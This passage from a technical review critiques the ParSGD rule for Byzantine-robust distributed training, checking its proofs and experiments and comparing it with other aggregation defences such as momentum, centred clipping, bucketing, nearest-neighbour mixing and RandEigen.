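When a failed run would be expensive, q should be a credible upper limit on the number of distant faults, plus a small margin. In Chen and colleagues' tests, assuming one fault too few hurt results far more than assuming one too many. But setting q just below n/2 as a precaution is a poor default when workers' data differ. With fifty workers and five faults, it raises the lower bound on κ about ninefold, from 0.125 to 1.143. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* notes that its rule needs an estimate of the number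 of faults, as do the trimmed mean and Krum. A median doesn't need this estimate, but its worst-case error without faults is as large as that of a trimmed mean set to tolerate faults in nearly half the workers.

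## ParSGD, a rule proposed for both assumptions

Wu and colleagues presented ParSGD (partial synchronous stochastic gradient descent) at an IEEE conference on big data in December 2021. They designed it to work whether faulty gradients lie far from the honest ones or among them. For each parameter, the server takes the median and averages it with the nearest values. No fixed rule can be the most accurate in both cases, so we should judge ParSGD by whether it keeps the error small enough in both for training to succeed.

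### How ParSGD works

In synchronous training, the server waits for every worker before it updates the model, so one crashed worker can hold up everything. In asynchronous training, the server does not wait for the others. But Bouhata and colleagues point out that some gradients are then stale, because the workers computed them from parameters that have since changed. ParSGD is a compromise in which the server waits for a limited time. At each step, the server

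1. sends the current parameters to all n workers,
2. waits for up to 2·δt, where δt is its estimate of the longest time a message takes,
3. treats the c workers that have not replied as crashed and continues with the other n − c gradients,
4. sets f = (n − c − 1)/2, the largest number of faults that leaves an honest majority,
5. finds the median and the f values nearest to it for each parameter, and
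6. averages these f + 1 values to update the model.

An operator chooses the first δt, and the server recalculates it when all the gradients arrive in time. If the first δt is too short, slow honest workers may miss every deadline, and the server may never receive the full set of gradients it needs to correct δt.

Late honest workers also reduce the number of faults the server can tolerate. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious and three honest workers reply late. The server then has 47 gradients, and a majority of them, 24, are malicious. Wu and colleagues expect Byzantine workers to be slower than honest ones, but a worker that invents a vector doesn't have to compute a gradient and could easily reply first.

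In the earlier example with nine workers, three are faulty and the honest mean is 1.0. The server receives nine gradients, so it sets f to 4.

- In case A, the faulty workers send −50. The median is 0.8 and its four nearest values are 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2, so ParSGD returns 0.92.
- In case B, the faulty workers send 0.6. The median is again 0.8, but its four nearest values are 0.9 and three copies of 0.6, so ParSGD returns 0.70.

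| Rule | Error in case A | Error in case B |
|---|---|---|
| ParSGD | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Mean around the median, told of three faults | 0 | 0.317 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ParSGD is more accurate than the median when the faults are far away and less accurate when they are hidden. It behaves much like the mean around the median, an almost identical rule.

### Comparison with the mean around the median

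The mean around the median, from *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, averages the n − q values nearest to the median, where q is the assumed number of faults. ParSGD averages f + 1 values. If no worker crashes and n = 2q + 1, both rules average q + 1 values. For example, with nine workers and q = 4, the mean around the median also returns 0.92 in case A and 0.70 in case B.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies the mean around the median to whole models instead of gradients, partly to keep the copies on different servers close together.

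Wu and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as evidence that the median and Krum perform poorly, but they don't mention the mean around the median, which did best in almost all of that paper's tests. Their additions are the time limit and a fixed value of q, the largest that an honest majority allows.

The two rules differ slightly when the number of gradients is even. With fifty gradients, ParSGD's formula gives f = 24.5, which the server has to round. If it rounds down, it averages 24 received values together with the median, the midpoint of the two middle values. The mean around the median with q = 24 averages 26 received values.

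The fixed choice protects an operator who would otherwise assume too few faults. In one test in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, an attacker occasionally multiplied values sent to one of twenty servers by −10²⁰. Training with the mean around the median failed when q was 2 but succeeded with most larger values of q.

However, ParSGD discards more honest gradients when faults are rare. If five of fifty workers send distant values, the mean around the median with q = 5 averages all 45 honest gradients, while ParSGD averages about 25 values. Discarding honest gradients can also bias the result if the workers hold different data. With 49 workers, ParSGD tolerates 24 faults, so by the bound that Yang and colleagues proved, its worst-case squared error is at least 24/25 of the honest variance even when no worker is faulty.

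ParSGD can also be noisier than the median. With many workers, normally distributed noise and no faults, its variance is about 2.1·σ²/n, compared with 1.57·σ²/n for the median and σ²/n for the mean. With 49 workers, the typical errors are about 0.21σ, 0.18σ and 0.14σ, respectively. Although ParSGD averages many values, it chooses values close to the median, so when the median is too high, they tend to be too high as well.

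### What the proofs establish

Wu and colleagues analyse the strong assumption in Corollary 1. Suppose there are as many malicious workers as ParSGD allows, so the server receives f malicious gradients and f + 1 honest ones. Under the strong assumption, the f + 1 values nearest the median are the honest ones, so ParSGD returns the honest mean. With fewer malicious workers, it still averages only honest values but leaves some out. In case A, it returned 0.92 because it left out 1.4.

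Corollary 2 covers the weak assumption, under which some of the f + 1 values may be faulty. The argument has four steps:

1. Honest gradients come from a normal distribution, so their median equals the honest mean μ on average.
2. This remains true when fewer than half of the gradients are faulty.
3. The median is therefore close to μ, and values near the median are plausible honest values.
4. Their average still points in the right direction.

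The second step is false in general. In case A, the six honest values are symmetric around 1.0, but the three faults move the median to 0.8. Wu and colleagues give no argument for this step. They obtain the third step from their definition of weak resilience, which already requires the median to be almost equal to μ. The corollary therefore does not cover attacks that move the median, which are the ones the rule most needs to withstand.

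Proposition 2 gives a formula for ParSGD's error in one coordinate:

expected squared error = f·σ²/(f + 1)².

The typical error is the square root of this, √f·σ/(f + 1), which is at most σ/2 and is 0.196σ for f = 24. This assumes the output is the average of f independent honest values and a median with no error.

This conflicts with Corollary 1. If ParSGD returns the mean of f + 1 independent honest gradients, the variance is σ²/(f + 1), which is always larger than the corollary's formula allows. With three workers, one of which sends a distant value, the typical error is 0.71σ instead of the formula's 0.5σ. The gap almost disappears for large f. At f = 24, for example, the typical error is 0.200σ.

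For the weak case, Wu and colleagues assume that hidden faulty values, like honest ones, have mean μ and variance at most σ², and they reuse the calculation for independent honest values. If these assumptions held, the faults would be harmless and the server would not need a robust rule, because the plain mean of all n − c gradients would have a variance of at most σ²/(n − c), roughly half of ParSGD's σ²/(f + 1) in Corollary 1.

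The paper also counts the terms in the average inconsistently. Wu and colleagues define a set of f neighbours and the median, which makes f + 1 values. Their formula adds f + 1 neighbours and the median, which makes f + 2 terms, but divides by f + 1. If every worker sent 1 and f were 24, the formula would give 26/25 = 1.04. The extra neighbour is probably a misprint, because the proof of Proposition 2 gives the neighbours' expected sum as fμ, which is correct for f neighbours.

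### A guarantee that allows arbitrary faults

When ParSGD coincides with the mean around the median, an older proof covers it without restricting what faulty workers send. The argument in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* works one coordinate at a time:

1. Let D be the distance from the median to the farthest honest value. All n − q honest values are then within D of the median.
2. The rule keeps the n − q values nearest to the median. It can't keep one farther away than D, because all the honest values would be closer.
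3. The average of the kept values is therefore within D of the median.
4. The median itself lies within the honest range, because honest values are a majority.

From this, the paper proves that the expected squared error is at most 10(n − q)σ² per coordinate. The proof requires the honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution, not necessarily normal, with finite variance. For 49 workers with 24 faults, the limit on the typical error is √250·σ, or about 15.8σ, which is about 80 times the 0.196σ in Proposition 2.

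If faults can be biased, ParSGD's error can be far larger than in Proposition 2. Suppose the 24 faulty workers all copy the largest of the 25 honest values. That value becomes the median, and its 24 nearest neighbours are identical to it, so ParSGD returns that value. With normal noise, it is on average about two standard deviations above the true gradient, ten times the error in Proposition 2. The median has the same error, but the plain mean has only about half as much.

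Farhadkhani and colleagues bound a rule's error by a multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. For 49 workers, 24 of them faulty, and one parameter, the multiple is 1.92 for the mean around the median, and so for ParSGD, but 0.98 for the median. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that ParSGD is worse than the median.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also criticise proofs that require gradients to follow a particular distribution, because real gradients often don't. Their convergence theorem covers the mean around the median for any f below n/2, assuming only a smooth loss and unbiased gradients with bounded variance. However, the theorem applies when honest workers send momentum, and ParSGD's workers send plain gradients. In their experiments, robust averaging without momentum performed poorly against some attacks.

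### What happened in training

Wu and colleagues compared ParSGD with the plain mean, the median and Krum in simulations with fifty workers. The workers trained a small image network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) for 200 epochs, with batches of 100 examples and a step size of 0.05.

| Faults | ParSGD | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five crashed and 22 Byzantine workers | Tolerated them | Failed | Failed |
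| Reversed gradients from 12 to 24 workers, digits | Converged with up to 22 | Failed at about 18 | Failed at about 18 |
| Random noise from 20, 22 or 24 workers, photographs | Converged | Converged, with almost the same accuracy | Hardly converged |

The crash test mainly shows the value of the time limit. The other rules ran in synchronous mode, so the server waited for gradients that never arrived, but an operator could add the same time limit to any of them. With ParSGD, the server had 45 gradients after dropping the crashed workers. If all 22 Byzantine workers replied, they sent 22 of those gradients, which is the most faults ParSGD allows among 45.

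Wu and colleagues also use f for the actual number of malicious workers in a test, and don't say which value the server used in the average. Their algorithm gives 24 when no workers crash. If the server instead used the actual number, it would average fewer values when fewer workers were faulty, and with no faults it would return only the median.

#### Reversed gradients

Wu and colleagues say only that the constant that multiplied each reversed gradient was random, or 1 for simplicity. The constant matters because they also report that the plain mean cannot tolerate even one faulty worker.

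A constant of 1 would not explain that failure. With one reversed gradient among fifty, the mean would keep 96% of its length on average. With 24 reversed, it would keep 4% and still point in the right direction. A single worker would have to multiply its gradient by more than 49 to reverse the mean. If the reported failure came from a test, at least some of the reversed gradients were probably very long, and therefore easy to distinguish from honest ones early in training.

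We can explain why ParSGD outlasted the median against such distant faults by calculating each rule's bias. The table shows the average bias, in standard deviations of the honest values, when all the faulty values lie far below the honest ones. It assumes normal noise and f = 24 for ParSGD.

| Faulty workers among fifty | Bias of the median | Bias of ParSGD |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
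| 22 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

As distant faults become more common, the median moves towards the lowest honest value. ParSGD starts from the same median but also includes most of the honest values above it. When the fraction of faults is near its limit of one half, ParSGD leaves out only a few honest values, so its bias falls again. This is an advantage over the median, though the mean around the median would have no bias here if the server knew the exact number of faults.

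Near the limit, with 22 faulty workers, ParSGD's accuracy on digits fluctuated during training, but its loss was still the best of the four rules with 24. Wu and colleagues also refer to CIFAR-10 results for reversed gradients, but their CIFAR-10 graphs show only the noise test.

#### Random noise

In the noise tests, the faulty values had a mean of 0 or −100,000,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 200. Wu and colleagues call Krum the best solution for digits under this attack, but they say in their summary that ParSGD had the best accuracy on both data sets.

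With 24 faulty workers, ParSGD reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 99% on digits. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right digit is among the model's five most likely choices. Since there are only ten digits, random guessing would score 50%.

On CIFAR-10, the noise had a mean of 0 and a variance of 200. With 24 faulty workers, ParSGD's accuracy fluctuated less than the median's, and its loss was the best. Such two-sided noise usually moves the median little, which may explain why the two rules performed so similarly.

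Wu and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to faulty workers pretending to be correct. This explanation is doubtful, because Krum compares whole vectors, in which such noise is usually easy to spot. With 24 faulty workers, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 24 nearest neighbours. An honest vector has 25 honest neighbours, so its score should be much lower than that of a random vector. Krum's reliance on one noisy gradient, or the way the researchers implemented it, may better explain the failure. If so, the test provides little evidence of how the rules handle hidden faults.

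### The limits that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

Wu and colleagues say that ParSGD becomes vulnerable when more than 45% of workers are faulty (23 or more out of fifty), because the attackers can then easily move the median. They think accuracy fluctuates when close to half the workers are faulty because real gradients do not quite follow a normal distribution.

The ParSGD paper also accepts that many of the values near the median may be faulty if attackers imitate honest workers. It argues that training still converges because those values look normal. But a value can look normal and still be biased, so 45% is not a safe threshold against attackers who use this.

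### Small biases and other missing tests

The main gap in the experiments is a small bias shared by all the faulty workers. Baruch and colleagues had published such an attack in 2019, two years before ParSGD. Suppose a fifth of the workers all send a value one standard deviation above the honest mean. With normal noise and many workers, the rules have the following biases:

| Rule | Bias in honest standard deviations |
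|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.32 |
| Mean around the median, told the exact share of faults | 0.39 |
| ParSGD | 0.44 |

ParSGD does worst in this comparison because the false values shift the median towards them, and the server then averages the values nearest the median. The server keeps more than half of the false values. Even with a fifth of the workers faulty, well below the 45% threshold, its bias is more than twice that of the plain mean.

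The attack by Baruch and colleagues harmed their version of the trimmed mean, which is similar to ParSGD, more than it harmed the plain mean. With 51 workers, ten of them faulty, their rule averages the 31 values nearest to the median, while ParSGD would average 26. This similarity suggests that ParSGD would probably have suffered similar damage in that experiment.

Wu and colleagues did not compare ParSGD with the mean around the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or Bulyan. They report no results for workers with different data, and name federated learning as future work. They also do not report accuracy with no faulty workers, where discarding half of the gradients could do the most harm.

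No later study seems to have tested ParSGD by name. The bibliography website Researchr lists no citations of the paper, but this is weak evidence because such listings are often incomplete. Tests of the mean around the median give some evidence about how ParSGD would perform, provided the researchers set q close to half the number of workers. In the 2018 tests where that rule matched training without faults, only 6 of 20 workers were faulty. If the server knew this number, it averaged 14 gradients, whereas ParSGD would have averaged about 10.

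## Other ways to do well under both assumptions

ParSGD changes only how the server combines the gradients from one round, and no rule of this kind can be the most accurate for both distant and hidden faults. Other methods first bring the honest vectors closer together, which leaves less room for hidden faults. Some make better use of a single round, while others give the server information that is not in the gradients.

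### Worker momentum

With momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is its latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages.

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If their noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the noise in the average settles at σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). Averaging does not shrink a constant shift, so the shift becomes easier to see.

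In the earlier example, forty workers were honest, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and ten faulty workers added 0.5 to their gradients. The table shows what happens if the faulty workers keep adding 0.5 and also send running averages.

| β | Standard deviation of honest values | Bias of the mean | Bias of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
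| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Momentum does not reduce the mean's bias, because the faulty workers' shift carries through to the mean in full. The median's bias falls because it depends on the spread among honest workers, which momentum reduces. Even with a larger shift, the ten faulty workers could move the median by at most about 0.07 with β = 0.9, compared with 0.32 without momentum.

The workers have to do the averaging. If the server averaged its past outputs instead, the faulty workers would already have biased them. Momentum also needs a robust rule, because without one it did poorly against some attacks in tests by Farhadkhani and colleagues.

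Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that, with momentum and a suitable rule, the average squared gradient over T steps is of order

σ · √((1/n + f/n)/T).

The error falls to zero with enough training. No method can guarantee this if it ignores which worker sent which vector. With n = 50 workers, f = 5 of them faulty, 1/n + f/n is 0.12, compared with 0.02 without faults. Leaving out constants, training therefore needs about six times as many steps to reach the same error.

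The proof requires the same workers to stay faulty throughout. If a faulty worker could rejoin under a new name, it would no longer be linked to its history, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. A β very close to 1 also causes problems, because the running average then includes gradients from older versions of the model. Their theorem therefore makes 1 − β proportional to the step size.

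Momentum reduces the spread caused by sampling noise but not by heterogeneity, because only the noise changes at random between steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the differences in data have one of 0.5, the total spread is 1.12 without momentum, 0.55 with β = 0.9 and 0.505 with β = 0.99. No choice of β brings it below 0.5.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far any one worker can move the result. The server

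1. starts from a guess v, normally its output in the previous round,
2. computes the difference between each received vector and v,
3. shortens every difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and
4. adds the average of these differences to v.

It can repeat steps 2 to 4, but the researchers usually found that one pass was enough. With one pass, each worker can move the output by at most τ/n.

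Suppose v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5 in the nine-worker example, where the honest mean is 1.0 and three workers are faulty. One pass gives 0.83 when the faulty workers send −50 (case A) and 0.87 when they send 0.6 (case B). Both results are closer to the honest mean than the median's 0.8. But this depends on v being a good guess, since starting from v = 0, one pass gives only 0.17 in case A and 0.5 in case B.

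The proof holds only when at most a tenth of the workers are faulty. The operator must also choose τ to suit the spread among honest workers, which Farhadkhani and colleagues consider impractical because the server does not know the gradients' variance.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were faulty in most tests, and eleven in a test with short reversed vectors. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping was the best in almost every test. In a test without momentum, its accuracy hardly changed as the clipping radius τ varied from 0.1 to 1,000. This is limited evidence that the choice of τ matters little, because a radius of 1,000 probably leaves most vectors unchanged, and the rule is then almost the plain mean.

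### Bucketing

In bucketing, the server puts the received vectors into random groups of k, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This reduces variation from both noise and differences between workers' data.

Averaging first helps most when honest gradients form separate groups. In the earlier example, 1,001 honest workers each sent +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the median was always wrong by 1. If the server averages pairs before taking the median, about half the averages are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1. Their median is then 0, which is the true gradient.

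The drawback is that one faulty vector contaminates the average of its whole group. With fifty workers, five of them faulty, averaging in pairs gives 25 averages. Up to five of these are contaminated, so the faulty share can rise from 10% to 20%. Groups of five give ten averages, and if each faulty worker lands in a different group, half of the averages are contaminated and no rule can guarantee a bounded error.

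Karimireddy and colleagues prove in the bucketing paper that the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median falls to the best possible order, f/n times the honest variance, if the server chooses k correctly. The contaminated share must stay below a quarter for Krum and below half for the geometric median.

They repeated their fault-free test on rare and common digits, this time bucketing the vectors in pairs. In another test, five of 25 workers copied the same honest worker.

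| Rule | No faults | No faults, with bucketing | Copying | Copying, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing greatly improved Krum and the two medians, but none of them did better than the plain mean, which copying hardly harms. Centred clipping gave almost the same accuracy as the mean throughout, possibly because few vectors exceeded its clipping radius.

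In other tests on such data, momentum alone did not stop the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, but momentum with bucketing reduced the damage.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing groups vectors at random, and an unfavourable grouping can spread the faulty vectors across many groups, even when workers compute full gradients without noise. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no random step. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

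With fifty workers and five faults, each average contains 45 vectors, so any two averages share at least 40. They differ in at most five vectors each, so the honest workers' averages lie close together. But a hidden fault can be in almost all the averages and shift them in the same direction.

The nine-worker example shows both effects. Without mixing, the median is 0.8 in both cases. With mixing, the six honest values in case A all become 1.0 and the faulty ones become −24.6, so the median is 1.0, which is exactly right. In case B, five of the nine averages equal 0.683, so the median does too. Mixing therefore gives the median the same strengths and weaknesses as the mean around the median.

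If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes it to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This has the best possible order when faults are rare, but the constant is large. With fifty workers and one fault, the median's upper bound falls from 4.2 to 0.84. With five faults, it rises from 5.1 to 5.4, so the formula does not prove any improvement in that case.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them faulty, and very uneven data. All the methods used momentum. The table shows each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks harmed it most. Training without faults reached 98.0%.

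| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, and a server without clean test data could not determine when to stop. Mixing also lowered accuracy in one case, from 92.0% to 81.3% for the geometric median under the small shared shift from *A Little Is Enough*.

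The server must know f in advance and compare every pair of vectors, so computation time grows with n²d, as it does for Krum.

### Huber-loss aggregation

Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, combine the mean with the geometric median. Their rule penalises squared distances up to a threshold T, as the mean does. Beyond T, the penalty grows only in proportion to distance, as it does for the geometric median. The server computes the result in three steps:

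1. It starts from a guess.
2. It gives each vector a weight of 1 if it lies within T of the guess, and T divided by its distance otherwise.
3. It takes the weighted average as its new guess and repeats step 2 until the guess stops changing.

Centred clipping with a fixed radius reaches the same point if the server repeats it enough times, because in both methods a vector beyond the radius has the same amount of influence however far away it is. In practice, centred clipping differs because it usually starts from the previous round's output and stops after one pass.

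The choice of T decides which kind of fault the rule handles better:

| T | Output in case A | Output in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | −4.00 | 0.87 |

A small T gives the median's output in both cases. A large T gives the mean's output for hidden faults, but distant faults then do much more damage. At T = 0.5, the rule is less accurate than the median in case A and more accurate in case B.

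Zhao and colleagues prove that the rule's error has the same order as the trimmed mean's in both the share of faulty workers and the amount of data, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The rule also works better when nearly half the workers are faulty. With 40% faulty, the error term due to faults grows by a factor of 2.2, compared with 5 for the trimmed mean.

The server does not need to know f, but it does need a suitable T, which depends on the noise in honest gradients and on how many examples each worker holds. An operator must therefore estimate the spread of honest gradients instead of the number of attackers, which may be easier. The proof assumes sub-exponential noise. A version for workers with different data allows only moderate differences, and one term in its error does not shrink with more data.

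In tests with 500 workers, a fifth of them faulty, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold T to 1 for a linear regression and 0.2 for handwritten digits. They tested reversed gradients and attacks designed to defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and their own rule. Their rule was the most accurate overall, but on digits the median and the trimmed mean were only slightly worse. Its advantage grew when workers held different numbers of examples. For those tests, the researchers had set a separate threshold for each worker, smaller for those with more data because their honest gradients should be less noisy.

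### Filters for excess variance

If several faulty workers push in the same direction, they increase the variance in that direction. Filters look for this increase. Lee and colleagues propose a filter called RandEigen, which works as follows:

1. The server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most.
2. It measures how far each vector lies from the mean in that direction.
3. It removes vectors at random, with a probability proportional to this distance. The farthest vector always goes.
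4. It repeats these steps until the greatest variance stops changing, it has made 2f passes, or too few vectors remain.
5. It averages the remaining vectors.

Earlier filters needed to know the honest variance in advance to determine when to stop, and their computation grew at least as fast as d². RandEigen avoids both problems by looking for the direction in a small random projection of the vectors. With 1,000 parameters, it was about 15 times as fast as an earlier filter, and with over 8,000 it was more than 300 times as fast.

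A filter can detect shifts that are hard to see in any one parameter. Suppose ten of fifty workers send the honest mean plus one standard deviation in each of a million parameters, as in *A Little Is Enough*. If the noise is independent, the variance in the direction of the shift is about 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000² = 160,000, compared with about 20,000 in other directions. The faulty vectors lie 800 from the mean of all fifty in that direction, and the honest ones lie 200 from it. The first pass would therefore remove the ten faulty vectors and, on average, about ten of the forty honest ones. Krum would instead select one of the faulty vectors.

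The filter misses smaller shifts. If the ten workers shifted each parameter by only 0.3 standard deviations, the added variance of about 14,400 would not stand out. The filter also has little information to use when there is only one parameter. In case B, the first value it is certain to remove is 1.4, which came from an honest worker.

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the direction where it is largest, where ε, the share of faults, is at most 1/12. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it is large and becomes weaker as faults become rarer. The factor is 116 when ε is 1/12 and 903 when ε is 1%.

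With few workers, even a simple median has a better guarantee than RandEigen. For 48 workers with four faults, RandEigen's bound is at least 17 times the typical distance between an honest vector and the honest mean, compared with 2.2 times for the median. RandEigen may still be more accurate in practice. Lee and colleagues report that it countered ten attacks, remained effective with a fifth of the workers faulty, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% without an attack. They also warn that an attack might succeed while shifting each update only slightly.

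### What the new bounds mean for Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which Multi-Krum was more robust and faster to train than Krum. Their bounds on κ*, the smallest valid robustness coefficient, show how much of this advantage can be guaranteed in the worst case.

For the version that averages n − f vectors, they prove that κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of the workers are faulty. This is four times the lowest value possible for any rule. We can illustrate their argument with nine workers, two of them faulty:

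- Five honest workers send 0 and two send −1, so the honest mean is −0.29.
- The two faulty workers send 0.99.

Multi-Krum keeps the five zeros and both faulty values, because 0.99 is slightly closer to the zeros than −1 is. It returns 0.28, an error of 0.57. If the faulty workers sent 1.01 instead, Multi-Krum would drop their values and return the honest mean exactly. The rule therefore changes from exact to badly wrong very near the point where the strong assumption stops holding.

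The upper bound is less precise, especially when faults are rare. With one fault among fifty workers, κ* lies between 0.08 and 1.50. As f approaches zero, the upper bound approaches 1, even though Multi-Krum becomes the plain mean, whose true coefficient is zero.

A single coefficient also cannot describe performance under each assumption separately, because it reflects only the worst arrangement of faults. Multi-Krum has no error in case A, but its κ* would be the same if its error there were large.

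### Letting workers test two candidates

The limit on fixed rules does not apply if the server can obtain information that differs between the possible cases. In Yi and colleagues' two-phase method, the server forms one candidate model from the inner average, designed for distant faults, and another from the outer average, designed for hidden ones. It then obtains this information by having the workers measure both models' losses on new samples, and uses those losses to choose between the models.

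The model with the lower loss may not come from the update closer to the honest mean. In case B, the inner average was 0.683 and the outer average was 1.0. Suppose the honest mean is 0.683 and the loss is a parabola with curvature K. With a step size of 1/K, the inner average gives the lower loss. With half that step size, the outer average gives the lower loss, because its larger update makes up for the smaller step size. This mismatch does no harm, since the purpose of training is to lower the loss.

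Faulty workers can also report false losses. If the server averaged the reported losses, one worker could decide the result by reporting an enormous loss for one candidate. A majority vote limits this, but the faulty workers' votes mean that fewer honest workers can be wrong. With three faulty workers among nine, at least five of the six honest workers must choose correctly. If each honest worker independently has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, the vote is right about 89% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if all nine were honest.

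When workers have different data, even honest ones may disagree about which model is better. In the earlier example with 45 Portuguese speakers' phones and five Finnish speakers' phones, the majority would prefer the model that suits Portuguese.

A mixture of faults can also make one of the candidates very inaccurate. Suppose one faulty worker sends −50 and the other two send 0.6. The outer average leaves out the three values of 0.6, one of which comes from an honest worker, and returns −7.4. The inner average returns 0.77, so the vote would choose a reasonable model but could not correct its error of 0.23.

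### Trusted data and repeated computation

A server that checks gradients against its own clean data needs neither votes nor an honest majority, but it needs much more data to detect smaller faults. In the earlier calculation, 160 trusted examples were enough to distinguish two honest means that differed by 0.317. The server would need about 1,600 examples for a difference of 0.1, and about 160,000 for a difference of 0.01. With that much representative data, it might not need the workers' data at all.

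Unrepresentative data causes a different problem. If the server holds only Portuguese text, it will treat correct gradients from Finnish text as suspicious.

Repeated computation, which Draco uses, also removes the ambiguity. If 2f + 1 workers compute the gradient of the same examples, at least f + 1 of them return the correct answer, so the server can take the majority answer. This works only if honest workers return identical results.

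This approach requires a lot of redundant computation. With fifty workers and five faults, eleven workers must compute each gradient, so a round produces only four different gradients instead of up to fifty. The server must also hold the data, and Karimireddy and colleagues mention training on a public cloud and volunteer computing as typical examples of this setting.

Occasional checks would take less computation. If the server recomputed a random 5% of each worker's gradients, a worker that cheated at every step would have a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection for 100 steps. This would catch even very small errors, but the server would still need access to the data.

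### Changing the rule during training

An operator might combine several rules, for example by using Multi-Krum when some vectors are far away and the median when none are. If the server chooses the rule from the current gradients alone, the limit still applies, because the combination is itself a fixed rule that gives the same output whenever it receives the same vectors. But the combination can be a better compromise than either rule alone.

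Using past rounds lets the server recognise workers that repeatedly send unusual vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues discuss a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that keeps a list of suspected workers. If the server removes suspects permanently, a mistake excludes an honest worker for the rest of training. If it clears the list at regular intervals, the result depends heavily on the length of those intervals. The proof also assumes that gradient noise never exceeds a fixed limit, but even normally distributed noise can exceed any limit.

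A server can also adjust one rule instead of switching between several. As honest vectors move closer together during training, a fixed clipping radius becomes too large and leaves more room for hidden faults. Karimireddy and colleagues call choosing the radius automatically an important open question. In their bucketing experiments, they set the radius to 10/(1 − β) for every attack.

### How the methods compare

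| Method | Distant faults | Hidden faults | Heterogeneity | Cost | Extra trust or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum with centred clipping | Small effect with a suitable radius | Smaller effect as noise averages out | Remains | O(nd) per pass | Suitable radius; faulty workers stay the same |
| Bucketing | Small effect while enough groups are clean | Less harm from copying | Smaller differences between group averages | O(nd) plus the rule | Upper limit on f |
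| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Often no effect | Can shift all averages together | Smaller differences when faults are rare | O(n²d) plus the rule | Value of f |
| Huber-loss aggregation | Limited effect with a small T | Between the median and the mean | Moderate differences only | O(nd) per pass | Size of the honest noise |
| RandEigen | Filter removes most of them | Filter finds large shared shifts but misses small ones | Unusual honest vectors may be lost | Roughly O(nd) | Share of faults, at most 1/12 for the proof |
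| Multi-Krum | No error when far enough away | Can favour identical copies | Can ignore a minority | O(n²d) | Value of f |
| Two-phase method | Inner average | Outer average | Votes may favour the majority's data | Second exchange and two loss tests | Enough honest, accurate votes |
| Trusted data | Easy to detect | Need many examples to detect | Depends on how representative the data are | Extra gradients on the server | Clean, representative data |
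| Repeated computation | No effect | No effect | No effect on fault correction | 2f + 1 copies of each gradient | Server can share the data |
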